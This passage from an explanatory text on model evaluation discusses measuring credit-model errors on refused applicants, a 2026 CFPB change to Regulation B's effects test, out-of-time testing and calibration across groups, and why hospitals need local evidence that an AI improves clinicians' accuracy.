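Measuring it is harder than it looks in the table, because the bank doesn't normally find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, which costs money, or check whether refused applicants later repaid loans from other lenders. Default rates among approved applicants are easier to obtain but leave out the people the model may have wrongly refused.

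A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 gives American lenders less legal reason to check for unequal effects, though the 160 women in the example have the same grievance as before. The rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. Under that test, a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court, and KPMG (2026) notes that other statutes and state laws on unequal effects are unchanged.

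The bank also needs to test the model on loans it did not use for training. If it trained the model on loans from 2022 to 2024, it can compare the model's predictions for loans from 2025 with what happened to those loans. Among applicants with a predicted default risk of 20%, about 20% should default, both overall and within each important group. The bank should also test a simpler model on the same loans. If the simpler model is only slightly less accurate, it may be the better choice because people can read it directly. The bank has to repeat these tests as the economy and its customers change.

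A hospital needs the same evidence from its own patients, since its equipment, treatments and patients' illnesses may differ from those at a hospital where the model works. It also needs to know whether care improves when clinicians use the model. In one of the studies described earlier, neurosurgeons read brain scans more accurately with an AI's predictions than on their own. That improvement is a better reason to use the AI on a patient than a heatmap that highlights the right part of the scan.
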